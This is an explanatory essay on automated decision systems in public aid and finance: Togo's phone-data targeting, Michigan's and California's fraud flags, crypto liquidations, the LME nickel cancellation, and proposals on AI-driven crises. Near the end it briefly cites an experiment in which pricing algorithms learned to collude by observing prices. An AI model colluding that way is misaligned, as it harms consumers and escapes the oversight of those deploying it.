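Togo launched a cash aid programme called Novissi on 8 April 2020. It first served informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers. Men received about $20 a month and women $22.50, for three months. People registered by dialling a code on any mobile phone, and the government checked their occupations in its voter registry. It sent payments through the phone network to about 510,000 people.

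The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside. It had no social registry, which is a list of households with information on their income or possessions, and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method that they developed with the government and the charity GiveDirectly:

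1. An existing model had estimated the relative wealth of every 2.4 km square of Togo from satellite images, after training on household surveys from neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged the squares in each canton, the smallest administrative unit, giving more weight to squares with more inhabitants. The government chose the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.
2. In September 2020 interviewers telephoned people who, judging by their phone records, lived in those cantons. The researchers put 12 facts about each person's possessions and household into a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how much a household consumes. This gave them estimates for 8,915 people.
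3. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. From these the researchers calculated up to 1,042 features of each subscriber's phone use, such as how many places the person called from. A machine-learning model then found the combinations of features that best predicted the proxy means test.
4. The model scored every subscriber in the country. Anyone with a voter card from an eligible canton could register, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimated consumption. It had enough money for 29% of the people who registered.

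Paying everyone a smaller amount would have avoided the need to choose recipients. The $4 million budget came to about $26 for each of the 154,238 registrants, or about $89 each if only the poorest 29% were paid. Aiken and colleagues compared these options on the assumption that the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a person's consumption, so a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. Under this assumption, every method of choosing recipients did better than equal payments, provided the government picked a suitable number of recipients.

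### Whom the model reached and whom it missed

The exclusion error is the share of eligible people (in the evaluation, the poorest 29%) whom a system leaves out. The table gives this error for the rural programme, based on the phone survey, and for a hypothetical national programme, based on a 2018–2019 survey that measured the consumption of 4,171 households with phones.

| Method of choosing recipients | Rural programme | National simulation |
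|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | used as the benchmark | 37% |

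If aid went to 290 of every 1,000 rural subscribers, the phone model would reach 136 of the poorest 290, choosing the poorest prefectures would reach 113, and a lottery would reach about 84. The model's other 154 payments would go to people outside the poorest 290, but most of them would probably still be poor, because by the survey's estimates 76% of respondents lived on less than $1.90 a day.

The phone model therefore outperformed the geographic methods that the government was considering, but not the scorecard or the proxy means test, which would both have required a registry with details of every household. The 37% figure also makes the proxy means test look too accurate, because the researchers calibrated and tested it on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate over time.

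A policy of paying farm workers first would have worked almost as well as the phone model in the rural programme and slightly better nationally. The government could have done this with its voter registry and survey data, without phone records, but did not consider it.

The evaluation has weaknesses. The researchers had helped design the system they were judging. In the rural programme, they measured poverty with a formula that explains only about 48% of the variation in households' consumption, and they trained the phone model to predict the formula's scores. The model's advantage over geographic methods is probably real, because they tested it on people it had not been trained on and the national simulation used actual consumption. In that simulation, though, the advantage is only two to five percentage points.

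The model also needed recent data. When the researchers used a model and phone records from 2018 and 2019 instead, the share of payments reaching the poorest 29% fell by five to seven percentage points, nearly as much as the newer model had gained over geographic methods. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been in use in 2019, so they had no score. Togo finished its survey just before the programme expanded, whereas OFHEO, the American mortgage regulator, had used the same coefficients for years.

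### People without phones and later studies

All these figures describe people with phones. In rural Togo in 2018–2019, 33% of women and 71% of men owned one. People could register a SIM card on a borrowed phone, but those with neither a SIM card nor access to a phone could not receive the money. Households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not, so the programme was most likely to miss people who were poorer than average.

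Many people with phones were also never assessed by the model, because they never completed registration. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts, so only about 29% of voters registered. Those who tried were somewhat poorer than average, which helped direct the money to people who needed it. A better model would not have helped people who had not heard of the programme or could not read the phone menu.

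Aiken and colleagues found that, among the household heads they checked, the phone model did not wrongly exclude women or particular ethnic groups more often than others. This does not offset the large gap in phone ownership.

The evaluation contains no figures on appeals. Applicants the model rejected would have had trouble contesting a score that combined hundreds of features of phone use, whereas an informal worker in Lomé could at least check whether the voter registry listed their occupation correctly.

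The method also raises privacy concerns. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study from rural Togo, explains that phone records show who contacted whom, when, and through which cell tower. They do not contain conversations. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and obtained consent from the people they interviewed, but acknowledged that outsiders can often identify some people in such data.

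Togo's cash transfer programme paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021). Later research supports using phone records to choose recipients when better data are missing, but also shows the method's limits. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that models trained on the Togolese data were more accurate in some regions than in others. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested whether phone records could identify the recipients of an Afghan programme for the very poorest households. On a scale where 0.5 is random choice and 1 is perfect, the phone model scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a list of possessions and 0.71 for measured consumption, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026).

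### Michigan's automated fraud findings

American states had a recent warning about using automated systems to find fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 it introduced a computer system called MiDAS, and it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, explains how MiDAS produced fraud findings:

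1. It compared claims from the previous six years with employers' wage reports, spreading each quarter's earnings evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks. That person's truthful reports of earning nothing would look false.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to look at the account.
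3. If the person did not reply, or chose certain answers, the system recorded fraud. These were fixed rules, which a summary of a court case on Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) calls "logic trees", rather than statistical predictions.
4. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties of up to 400%, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings with the US Department of Labor and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. Most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS had treated a discrepancy, or a failure to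 answer, as evidence of intent.

The same review eventually covered 62,784 cases. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud.

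Michigan stopped making findings by computer alone in August 2015 and agreed to refund $20.8 million. In 2022, it settled a class action for another $20 million. A court ruling had limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

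### California's backlog and its fraud problem

California normally receives about 40,000 unemployment claims a week. In the first two months of the pandemic it averaged 500,000 a week, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The Employment Development Department, which pays the benefits, checked identities automatically where it could and sent about 40% of claims to staff. Staff could process about 2,000 claims a day, but from May to July 2020 they received an average of 24,000 a day. By September the backlog had reached 1.7 million claims, which would have taken them 850 days to clear.

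A review ordered by the governor found that manual checks uncovered only one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff had singled out for closer examination. Manual checking was therefore inaccurate, and it was not a realistic alternative at that scale.

Meanwhile, criminals were stealing benefits, mostly from a new federal programme for self-employed workers. The department could not check these workers' claims against employers' payroll records, and because applicants could backdate their claims, a first payment could be worth several thousand dollars. The Legislative Analyst's Office reports that the state later suspected fraud in $18.7 billion of the $146 billion of federal benefits and $1.3 billion of the $35 billion of state benefits. Gilman cites a federal estimate that unemployment fraud nationwide came to between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic.

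The department had missed simpler ways to stop some of this. The California State Auditor (2021) found that it took four months, and more than 5.6 million claims, to automatically stop payments on certain suspicious claims. It had also paid $810 million on claims in prisoners' names because it did not compare claimants' names with lists of inmates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). Most states already made this comparison, which requires no prediction. Managers also lifted a safeguard they did not properly understand, letting through 77,000 suspicious claims worth more than $1 billion, according to the Daily Journal's *Negligence and missteps led to benefits fraud, says auditor*.

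### The 1.1 million stopped claims

In December 2020 the department hired Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims that predated its stricter identity checks. Each claim received a fraud score, and the department used these scores to stop payment on 1.1 million claims around the end of the year without warning the claimants. To have payments resumed, they had to prove their identity through ID.me, a service that compares a photo or video of a person's face with an identity document. If they did not, the department would close their accounts permanently.

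The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) gave a higher number in January, writing that the department had suspended 1.4 million claims. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* explains the difference: the department directed 1.1 million of those claimants to verify their identity. By 18 February, about 409,000 had done so and 454,000 had never opened the email. Only 67,000 claims were known or suspected to be fraudulent at that point.

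In the end, more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims got their accounts unfrozen after weeks of missed payments, according to a later summary by the Legislative Analyst's Office. At least 55% of the stopped claims were therefore genuine. The true share is probably higher, because failing to verify an identity does not prove fraud. Some claimants had already used up their benefits and had no reason to respond, and others may have given up. Reaching the department by telephone was close to impossible, since fewer than 1% of callers got through to a member of staff, according to KQED's *Why Are California Unemployment Checks So Hard to Get?*

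The State Auditor found that the department did not measure how well any of its fraud-detection tools worked, so it could not tell which ones merely delayed payments to honest people. In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office advised lawmakers not to make the scoring contracts permanent.

### Why a fairly accurate flag hits so many honest people

A false positive here is an honest claim that the system flags as fraudulent. The number of false positives depends on both the quality of the system and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are fraudulent.

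Suppose a system checks 10 million claims. It flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800,000 | 800,000 | 31% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 900,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 450,000 | 950,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 990,000 | 92% |

If b is the base rate of fraud, d the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, and f the share of honest claims that it flags, then the share of flagged claims that are honest is f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b). When honest claims vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, most flagged claims can be honest even if the system flags only a small share of honest claims.

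The bottom row is close to normal conditions in California's programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) estimates that fraud usually affects less than 1% of claims. During the pandemic the rate was much higher, but officials did not know how high. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *More than 800K California EDD claims paid out more than 21 days* reports that in January 2021 the state's labour secretary described about 10% of the money paid so far as confirmed fraud and another 17% as suspicious. The later fraud estimate of $20 billion is about 11% of all benefits. These are shares of money, not claims, but an official who expected 27% fraud would have trusted the flags more than one who expected 11%.

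If 10% of the 10 million claims that California reviewed were fraudulent, 9 million were honest. On that assumption, the department stopped at least 600,000 honest claims, or 6.7%, and the other 500,000 claims it stopped included at most half of the 1 million fraudulent ones. The system therefore stopped more honest claims than fraudulent ones, even though it left up to 93% of honest claimants alone.

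Stopping at least 600,000 honest claims to stop at most 500,000 fraudulent ones was worthwhile only if preventing one fraud was worth at least 1.2 times the harm of interrupting one honest claim. That could be true when a criminal was about to collect several thousand dollars, but in September, before it bought the scores, the department had already stopped paying automatically for earlier weeks. An honest worker would eventually get the missing money, but might fall behind on rent in the meantime.

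### Paying first or stopping first

Novissi and California's fraud flags differed mainly in how they affected people whose cases were in doubt. Novissi's model added people to a list of recipients, so someone it wrongly rejected went without help but did not lose an income. California's system interrupted payments that people were already living on and treated them as suspects who had to prove their innocence. Michigan had gone further by treating a missed questionnaire as proof of fraud.

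Adding people can also do harm. Novissi had a fixed budget, so each payment to someone better off left less for poorer people. Its errors were also less visible, because people who never registered had no stopped payment to complain about. In both places people received aid only if they took some action, which was hardest for those without a phone, an up-to-date email address or the ability to follow on-screen instructions.

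California could have responded to the scores by warning claimants and paying them for two more weeks while they verified their identities, instead of stopping payments first. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, this would have cost about $330 million, excluding any federal supplements, if all the remaining 500,000 claims were fraudulent. That is less than 2% of the suspected fraud. In a related case in July 2021, the department began paying people before their eligibility interviews because the waits were long.

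Paying claims before checking them also has risks. In April 2020, following federal guidance, California began paying some claims before confirming eligibility. Fraud surged that summer, though probably mainly because of the federal programme's weak checks. A quick identity check before the first payment avoids much of the conflict between paying quickly and preventing fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office credits the identity-verification company ID.me with speeding up payments and keeping out people with stolen identities. But it recommended that legislators consider alternatives after the company's chief executive admitted that ID.me had compared faces with large databases without telling its clients.

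Requiring a person to review each case does not help much if payments stop until the review is finished. Michigan has required trained staff to review potential fraud cases since 2015. In December 2022 its unemployment agency still had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit quoted by Michigan Capitol Confidential.

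## Forced sales of collateral: crypto lending in 2020 and 2025, and the London nickel market in 2022

California could restart a benefit payment it had stopped by mistake, but a forced sale of collateral is much harder to undo. In March 2020 programs run by the crypto lender MakerDAO sold borrowers' collateral, in many cases for practically nothing. In October 2025 crypto exchanges' programs closed the positions of winning traders because the losers could not pay. In March 2022 managers at the London Metal Exchange (LME) instead stopped the process by cancelling a morning's nickel trades.

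### How a MakerDAO loan worked

MakerDAO runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared transaction ledger that many computers maintain). A borrower locks collateral, usually Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH), in a "vault" and receives Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. In 2020 the collateral had to be worth at least 150% of the loan.

Suppose a borrower locks up 100 ETH at $194 each, the price before the crash, and borrows 10,000 Dai. The collateral ratio is $19,400 / $10,000, or 194%. It reaches 150% when ETH falls to $150. Below that price, the program seizes the collateral, adds a 13% penalty to the debt and auctions the ETH in lots of 50. The bidders, called keepers, mostly use programs of their own. Each auction has two phases:

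1. Keepers offer rising amounts of Dai for the whole lot, until one of them offers the full debt and penalty. In the example, this is 5,650 Dai per lot.
2. They then compete to accept less ETH for that amount. The borrower gets back the rest.

*Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) records a small auction from June 2020 in which keepers first asked for 0.150 ETH in return for 26.2 Dai and eventually accepted 0.115 ETH. Competition between bidders raised the price from about 175 to 228 Dai per ETH, and nothing else in the process would have raised it.

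### Winning bids of zero

On 12 March 2020 ETH fell 43%, to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* So many people tried to move money that transactions queued, and those offering higher fees went first. The average fee rose more than sixfold. MakerDAO's price feed also got stuck in the queue, showing $166 when ETH was trading at around $130. The delay gave some borrowers time to add collateral. But when the feed caught up, its price dropped more than 20% at once and set off many liquidations together. Some borrowers had paid for software that would rescue their vaults at a chosen ratio, but the price jumped past that ratio.

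MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports 4,447 auctions for around 1,200 vaults, with only about four keepers active. One keeper's program had technical trouble, and another keeper ran out of Dai. The other two bid barely above zero and won whenever nobody outbid them in time. An earlier rule change had cut the minimum duration of a bid from three days to ten minutes.

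The table shows what could happen to the loan in the example.

| Auction result | Dai raised | ETH returned to borrower | Debt left without collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, at $150 per ETH | 11,300 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Competitive, at $130 per ETH | 11,300 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Winning bid of zero | 0 | 0 | 10,000 Dai |

The borrower in the last row still has the 10,000 Dai, so they lose the 13 to 25 ETH that a competitive auction would have returned to them. MakerDAO bears the rest of the loss.

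The losses fell on both vault owners and holders of MKR, the token that carries voting rights over MakerDAO's system. Bidders who offered zero Dai won about $8.3 million of collateral, according to CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*. MakerDAO was left with a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai, and its programs covered nearly all of it by creating and selling 20,980 new MKR, which diluted existing holders. A community member quoted in The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) estimated that vault owners received up to $2.5 million less than perfect auctions would have returned.

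The liquidations were also self-reinforcing, because they increased demand for Dai and made loans more expensive to repay. Borrowers needed Dai to save their vaults, and keepers needed it to bid. According to *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019), a paper later updated to cover the crash, borrowers paid premiums of about 10%, so repaying 10,000 Dai cost roughly $11,000.

*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) treats the congestion as a deliberate attack, in which someone flooded the network with worthless transactions before bidding zero. MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule this out. Either way, the auction needed a defence against congestion, because many people use the network at once during a crash.

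MKR holders could override the settings only by voting, and the worst auctions were over before they voted. They decided not to shut the system down, but they raised the lot size to 500 ETH, which reduced the number of auctions, and made each auction longer. MakerDAO later reversed the direction of bidding. *StableSims* (2022) explains that the price now starts high, at a level taken from the price feed, and falls until somebody buys. If it falls too far, the auction has to restart, so a lone bidder can no longer win with an offer of zero.

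### The vote on compensation

In September 2020 MKR holders voted on whether to compensate vault owners. MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) offered rates from 3% to 24.67% of the collateral's value, less any amount already returned to the owner. The highest rate is (150 − 113) / 150, the share a borrower would recover if the collateral sold at exactly the trigger price. The borrower in the example would have received MKR worth 3,700 Dai.

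Only 38 holders took part, and 65% of the votes opposed any compensation. Each MKR carried one vote, so borrowers without MKR had no say. CoinDesk pointed out that holders had a reason to vote no, because MakerDAO would have paid the compensation in new MKR and diluted them again. In their defence, holders had already absorbed about twice the estimated loss to borrowers, but unlike borrowers, they controlled the auction settings.

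### Closing the winners' positions

Most crypto trading with borrowed money uses perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with around 10 to 15 times for index futures in Chicago, according to Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*. With so little collateral behind each position, a sudden price move can leave losers owing more than they have. Automatic deleveraging is the exchange's last resort when this happens:

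1. A trader deposits $1,000 and buys 100 units of a coin at $100 each, a position of $10,000. At $90 the deposit is gone, so the exchange plans to sell the position at about $91.
2. The price jumps to $88 before the exchange can sell. The trader has lost $1,200, or $200 more than the deposit.
3. The exchange's insurance fund normally pays the $200.
4. If the fund is empty, the exchange picks a trader who bet on a fall by selling 100 units at $100, and closes both positions at $90. The winner makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, which covers the gap.

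The winner also loses the position, so someone who had sold the coin to protect other holdings against a fall is suddenly unprotected, probably during a crash.

Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, explain why exchanges do this immediately and by a published rule. Their customers are often anonymous and can withdraw money at any hour, so if an exchange took a week to decide who should bear a loss, customers would withdraw first. The rule is a commitment of the kind Kydland and Prescott recommended, but Chitra emphasises that traders can take bigger risks if they expect the winners to cover part of their losses.

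### October 2025

The crash of 10 October 2025 followed news about tariffs. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) lists it as a record liquidation cascade. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls it a "collateral-depeg cascade", meaning forced selling in which tokens that traders pledged at a supposedly stable value lose that value. Several exchanges resorted to automatic deleveraging. Most of the research concerns one of them, Hyperliquid, because it publishes its transactions. Outsiders cannot check each automatic closure at Binance, a much larger exchange.

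Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Its program made 34,983 forced closures affecting 19,337 accounts. Exchanges had designed automatic deleveraging to restore solvency in a single round, but Chitra and colleagues count about 16.

Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short and that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winners than it needed to. The best alternative that Chitra and colleagues tested reduced the excess to $3 million in a replay of the event.

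How much the winners lost is disputed. In an earlier version of his paper, Chitra treated the closures as cuts to traders' whole balances. He corrected this after critics objected that exchanges close positions and leave deposits alone. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) add in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* that closing a position at a fair market price costs the trader nothing at that moment. According to an analysis of Hyperliquid's records that they cite, the exchange closed winners' positions near the lowest prices, so these traders took their profit at a good time. They were lucky, because they would have missed further gains if prices had kept falling.

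### Which positions should go first

Most exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, rank winning traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and close positions starting at the top of the list. Campbell and colleagues propose "water-filling", which reduces the most leveraged positions to a common level. Chitra's fairness criteria favour a proportional cut for everyone.

Suppose three traders have bet that a price will fall. A has a $100,000 position backed by $10,000 (leverage of 10) and a profit of 2%. B has a $100,000 position backed by $20,000 (leverage of 5) and a profit of 6%. C has a $200,000 position backed by $100,000 (leverage of 2) and a profit of 20%. The exchange must close $80,000 of these positions.

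| Rule | Cut from A | Cut from B | Cut from C | Price rise that wipes out A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit × leverage | 0 | 0 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Proportional | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 12.5% |
| Intermediate (θ = −0.3) | $35,000 | $19,000 | $26,000 | 15% |
| Water-filling | $60,000 | $20,000 | 0 | 25% |

The ranking that most exchanges use takes the whole $80,000 from C, the safest account, and leaves A as exposed as before. C's owner could have avoided this by closing and immediately reopening the position, which would have reset the profit to zero without changing the risk. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) therefore excludes the entry price from its rules.

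Their paper also supplies the intermediate row. An account with leverage ℓ ends with leverage ℓ′, where

1 − e^(θℓ′) = λ(1 − e^(θℓ))

The exchange chooses θ, a negative number, in advance, then sets λ, which is the same for every account, so that the cuts add up to the required total. The cuts are nearly proportional when θ is close to zero and approach water-filling when θ is very negative. An exchange could use past data to find the most equal rule that keeps its risk below a chosen limit. In a replay of 18 Hyperliquid markets, water-filling and a range of intermediate settings beat the actual closures on the researchers' measures of both risk and fairness.

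The gain in safety from water-filling may be modest. For the first wave of closures, Campbell and colleagues estimate expected future losses of $538 million under Hyperliquid's actual choices, $532 million under water-filling and $531 million under the best allocation they could find. Water-filling achieved about 90% of the possible reduction in risk, and Hyperliquid about a third. Water-filling took under four seconds to calculate, while the best allocation took about 32 hours, too long for a crisis that lasts twelve minutes. But water-filling would have taken 40% of the total from a single account, compared with 11% for the largest account in the actual event.

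### Why nickel traders needed so much cash

A clearing house collects losses each day as variation margin and requires a deposit, called initial margin, against further losses. If a model sets that deposit from recent price swings, both kinds of margin rise in a crisis.

Suppose a mining company has sold futures on 6,000 tonnes of nickel to lock in a price, and the clearing house sets initial margin at the one-day 99% value-at-risk (2.33 × daily volatility × the position's value).

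| | Calm market | After the price jump |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| Daily volatility | 3% | 10% |
| Value of position | $180 million | $288 million |
| Initial margin | $12.6 million | $67.1 million |
| Variation margin paid | 0 | $108 million |

The company has to find another $162.5 million in cash. Its nickel has gained as much as the contracts have lost, but it cannot pay a margin call with metal it has not yet mined. If it buys back its contracts instead, it pushes the price up further.

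A clearing house can reduce the jump in initial margin by setting a minimum for the volatility it assumes. With a minimum of 6%, for example, initial margin would start at $25.2 million and rise by $41.9 million instead of $54.5 million. This makes trading more expensive in calm years and does not reduce variation margin, which was the main problem in London.

### The price bands that staff switched off

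After Russia invaded Ukraine, traders worried about the supply of nickel. Some companies had made very large bets on a lower price through private contracts that the LME could not see. According to Recycling Today, the independent review of the episode cites a news report naming the Chinese steelmaker Tsingshan as one of several companies with a large position of this kind. As the price rose, traders with these positions tried to close them by buying.

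The *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which imposed the penalty, describes what happened next. On Monday 7 March 2022 nickel opened just below $30,000 a tonne and closed at $48,075. The clearing house, LME Clear, demanded more than $7.4 billion in additional margin on nickel that day. Several members paid late. By 2:00 p.m. managers had stopped making margin calls, partly because members had an hour to pay and some calls were out of date before then. A committee considered a price limit that afternoon but decided it needed more work.

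The LME already had automatic limits called price bands. One band limited the gap between consecutive trades, and a wider one limited how far the price could move in an hour. The operations staff thought their job was to stop typing errors and faulty programs, and to let through any trade that people intended. On Monday, when nickel first hit the wider band, staff in Hong Kong raised it from $2,350 to $6,000.

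Hong Kong staff, usually a team of two, also watched the market overnight. Managers in London knew that another rise could bankrupt members, but they did not tell the team this or ask it to call them. At 4:49 a.m. London time on Tuesday, with nickel at $60,000 and traders complaining about rejected orders, the team suspended the price bands. It emailed managers to tell them, but they were asleep. The price reached $101,365 at 6:08 a.m. Two trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300, when the band would have allowed a difference of $540.

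A board member woke at about 5:30 a.m. and saw the nickel price on his phone. By 7:24 a.m. the price had fallen to about $80,000, and LME Clear's system had generated margin calls of $19.7 billion, due at 9:00 a.m. One member firm had already said it would default. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. It then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth $13.4 billion, and calculated margin from Monday's closing price. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges had cancelled only trades made at extreme prices.

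The managers who made these decisions did not know until about 9 March that their staff had switched off the bands. The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for weak controls and training. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the LME stressed that the regulator had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. Arithmetic supports the LME's point. A limit of $6,000 an hour would still have let the price rise from $60,000 at 4:49 a.m. to about $75,500 by 7:24 a.m., and margin calls on the same positions could have reached roughly $17 billion. The bands would have prevented the leap to $101,365 and given managers more time, but somebody would still have had to wake them.

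### The traders' objection and the courts

The cancellation wiped out the profits of traders who had sold nickel at Tuesday's high prices. The hedge fund Elliott put its loss at about $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street put its loss at about $15 million (The Independent, *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*). They argued that their trades were valid and that the exchange had no right to undo them. Elliott complained of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

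John Heilbron, of the US Office of Financial Research, supports the objection on economic grounds. A clearing house exists to ensure that contracts are honoured even if one side fails. The cancellation helped members avoid default at the expense of other traders. It also protected LME Clear's own capital from losses, and a clearing house that expects this protection has less reason to prevent the next crisis.

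Elliott and Jane Street argued in court that the LME's decision to cancel the nickel trades was irrational and interfered unlawfully with their possessions (Charlton, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *LME's Cancellation Of Nickel Trades Was Not Unlawful*). In November 2023 the High Court ruled that the LME could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances and did not have to consult traders first (Insurance Journal, 2023). Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024, when the Court of Appeal held that the law required the LME to have this power (City AM, *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*). One of the judges, Stephen Males, saw a real risk of a "death spiral" if the trades had stood (*Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*).

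These rulings establish that the LME acted lawfully, but not that it chose the best remedy. The risk of mass default weakens the traders' claim, because winners might not have collected all their profits from bankrupt losers. But partial payment was also possible. Some clearing houses' rules allow them to scale down winners' gains. If the losers could have paid $16 billion of a $20 billion bill, each winner would have received 80% of its gains. Campbell and colleagues criticise the LME for choosing an opaque intervention over an explicit procedure like this. In the LME's favour, OFR's *Lessons from Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022* (2025) describes such procedures as largely untested, and managers began discussing the overnight price rise less than three hours before the margin calls were due.

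### Who paid, how fast, and who could appeal

| | MakerDAO, 2020 | Hyperliquid, 2025 | LME, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settled the losses | Automatic auctions and token sales | Automatic closures by rank | Managers' decision |
| Who bore them | MKR holders (5.3 million Dai) and borrowers (up to $2.5 million) | Winning traders (an estimated excess of $45–52 million) | Traders with profits from cancelled trades (claims of about $471 million) |
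| Time taken | Auctions over hours, token sales over weeks | About 11 minutes | A few hours |
| Way to contest the result | Vote of MKR holders | None built into the program | Judicial review |

The automatic systems did not always distribute losses as their rules implied. MakerDAO's borrowers had accepted a 13% penalty, but some lost all their collateral because no one bid against the winners in the auctions. Hyperliquid's rule gave traders more warning of who would be next, although few could have expected it to run 16 times. The LME's winners had the least warning, because the exchange decided to cancel their trades after they were made, but they were the only group with an established route to an independent court.

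The speed of a decision made little difference to who could object to it. Hyperliquid's closures were final within minutes, and Chitra reports that traders threatened to sue exchanges afterwards. MakerDAO had six months to consider compensation, but it left the decision to the people who would have to pay the compensation.

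## Central bank proposals for automatic responses to AI-driven crises

The London Metal Exchange's managers had less than three hours to decide what to do about nickel. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to shorten such emergencies further, so crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They want central banks to choose their response in advance and let a program carry it out. Uthemann works at the Bank of Canada, but the proposals are the two economists' own. No AI-driven crisis of this kind has happened yet, so the evidence comes from a mathematical model, simulations and experience with older automatic systems.

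### Why AI could make runs faster

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models a market in which each investor either stays or runs by selling or withdrawing money. Running becomes more attractive when others run too, which economists call strategic complementarity. The market can survive the departure of up to a share θ of investors. Running earns nothing, while staying costs c, such as the interest on a loan, and earns b if there is no crisis.

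1. An investor who is undecided has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
2. From that investor's point of view, the market's chance of survival is θ, so staying is worth θ × b − c on average.
3. This equals zero when θ = c/b. If the market is weaker than that, investors run and it fails. If it is stronger, they stay.

Suppose c is 0.4 and b is 1. A market that can survive losing half its investors is safe, but one that can survive losing only 30% collapses, even though everyone would have gained 0.6 by staying.

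AI may give investors more accurate information about θ. The threshold stays at c/b, so crises do not become more frequent, but they become all-or-nothing. Near the threshold, a little bad news can move the market from almost no investors running to all of them running.

AI systems also tend to learn from similar data and have similar designs, so investors who use them react more to signals that everyone sees. If the shared signals are precise enough, the same market can survive or collapse, depending on what investors expect one another to do. Danielsson and Uthemann liken this to portfolio insurance. They also cite an experiment by the economist Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude just by observing prices.

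To add speed, suppose that people who try to run get out in time with probability p, while AI systems always succeed. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

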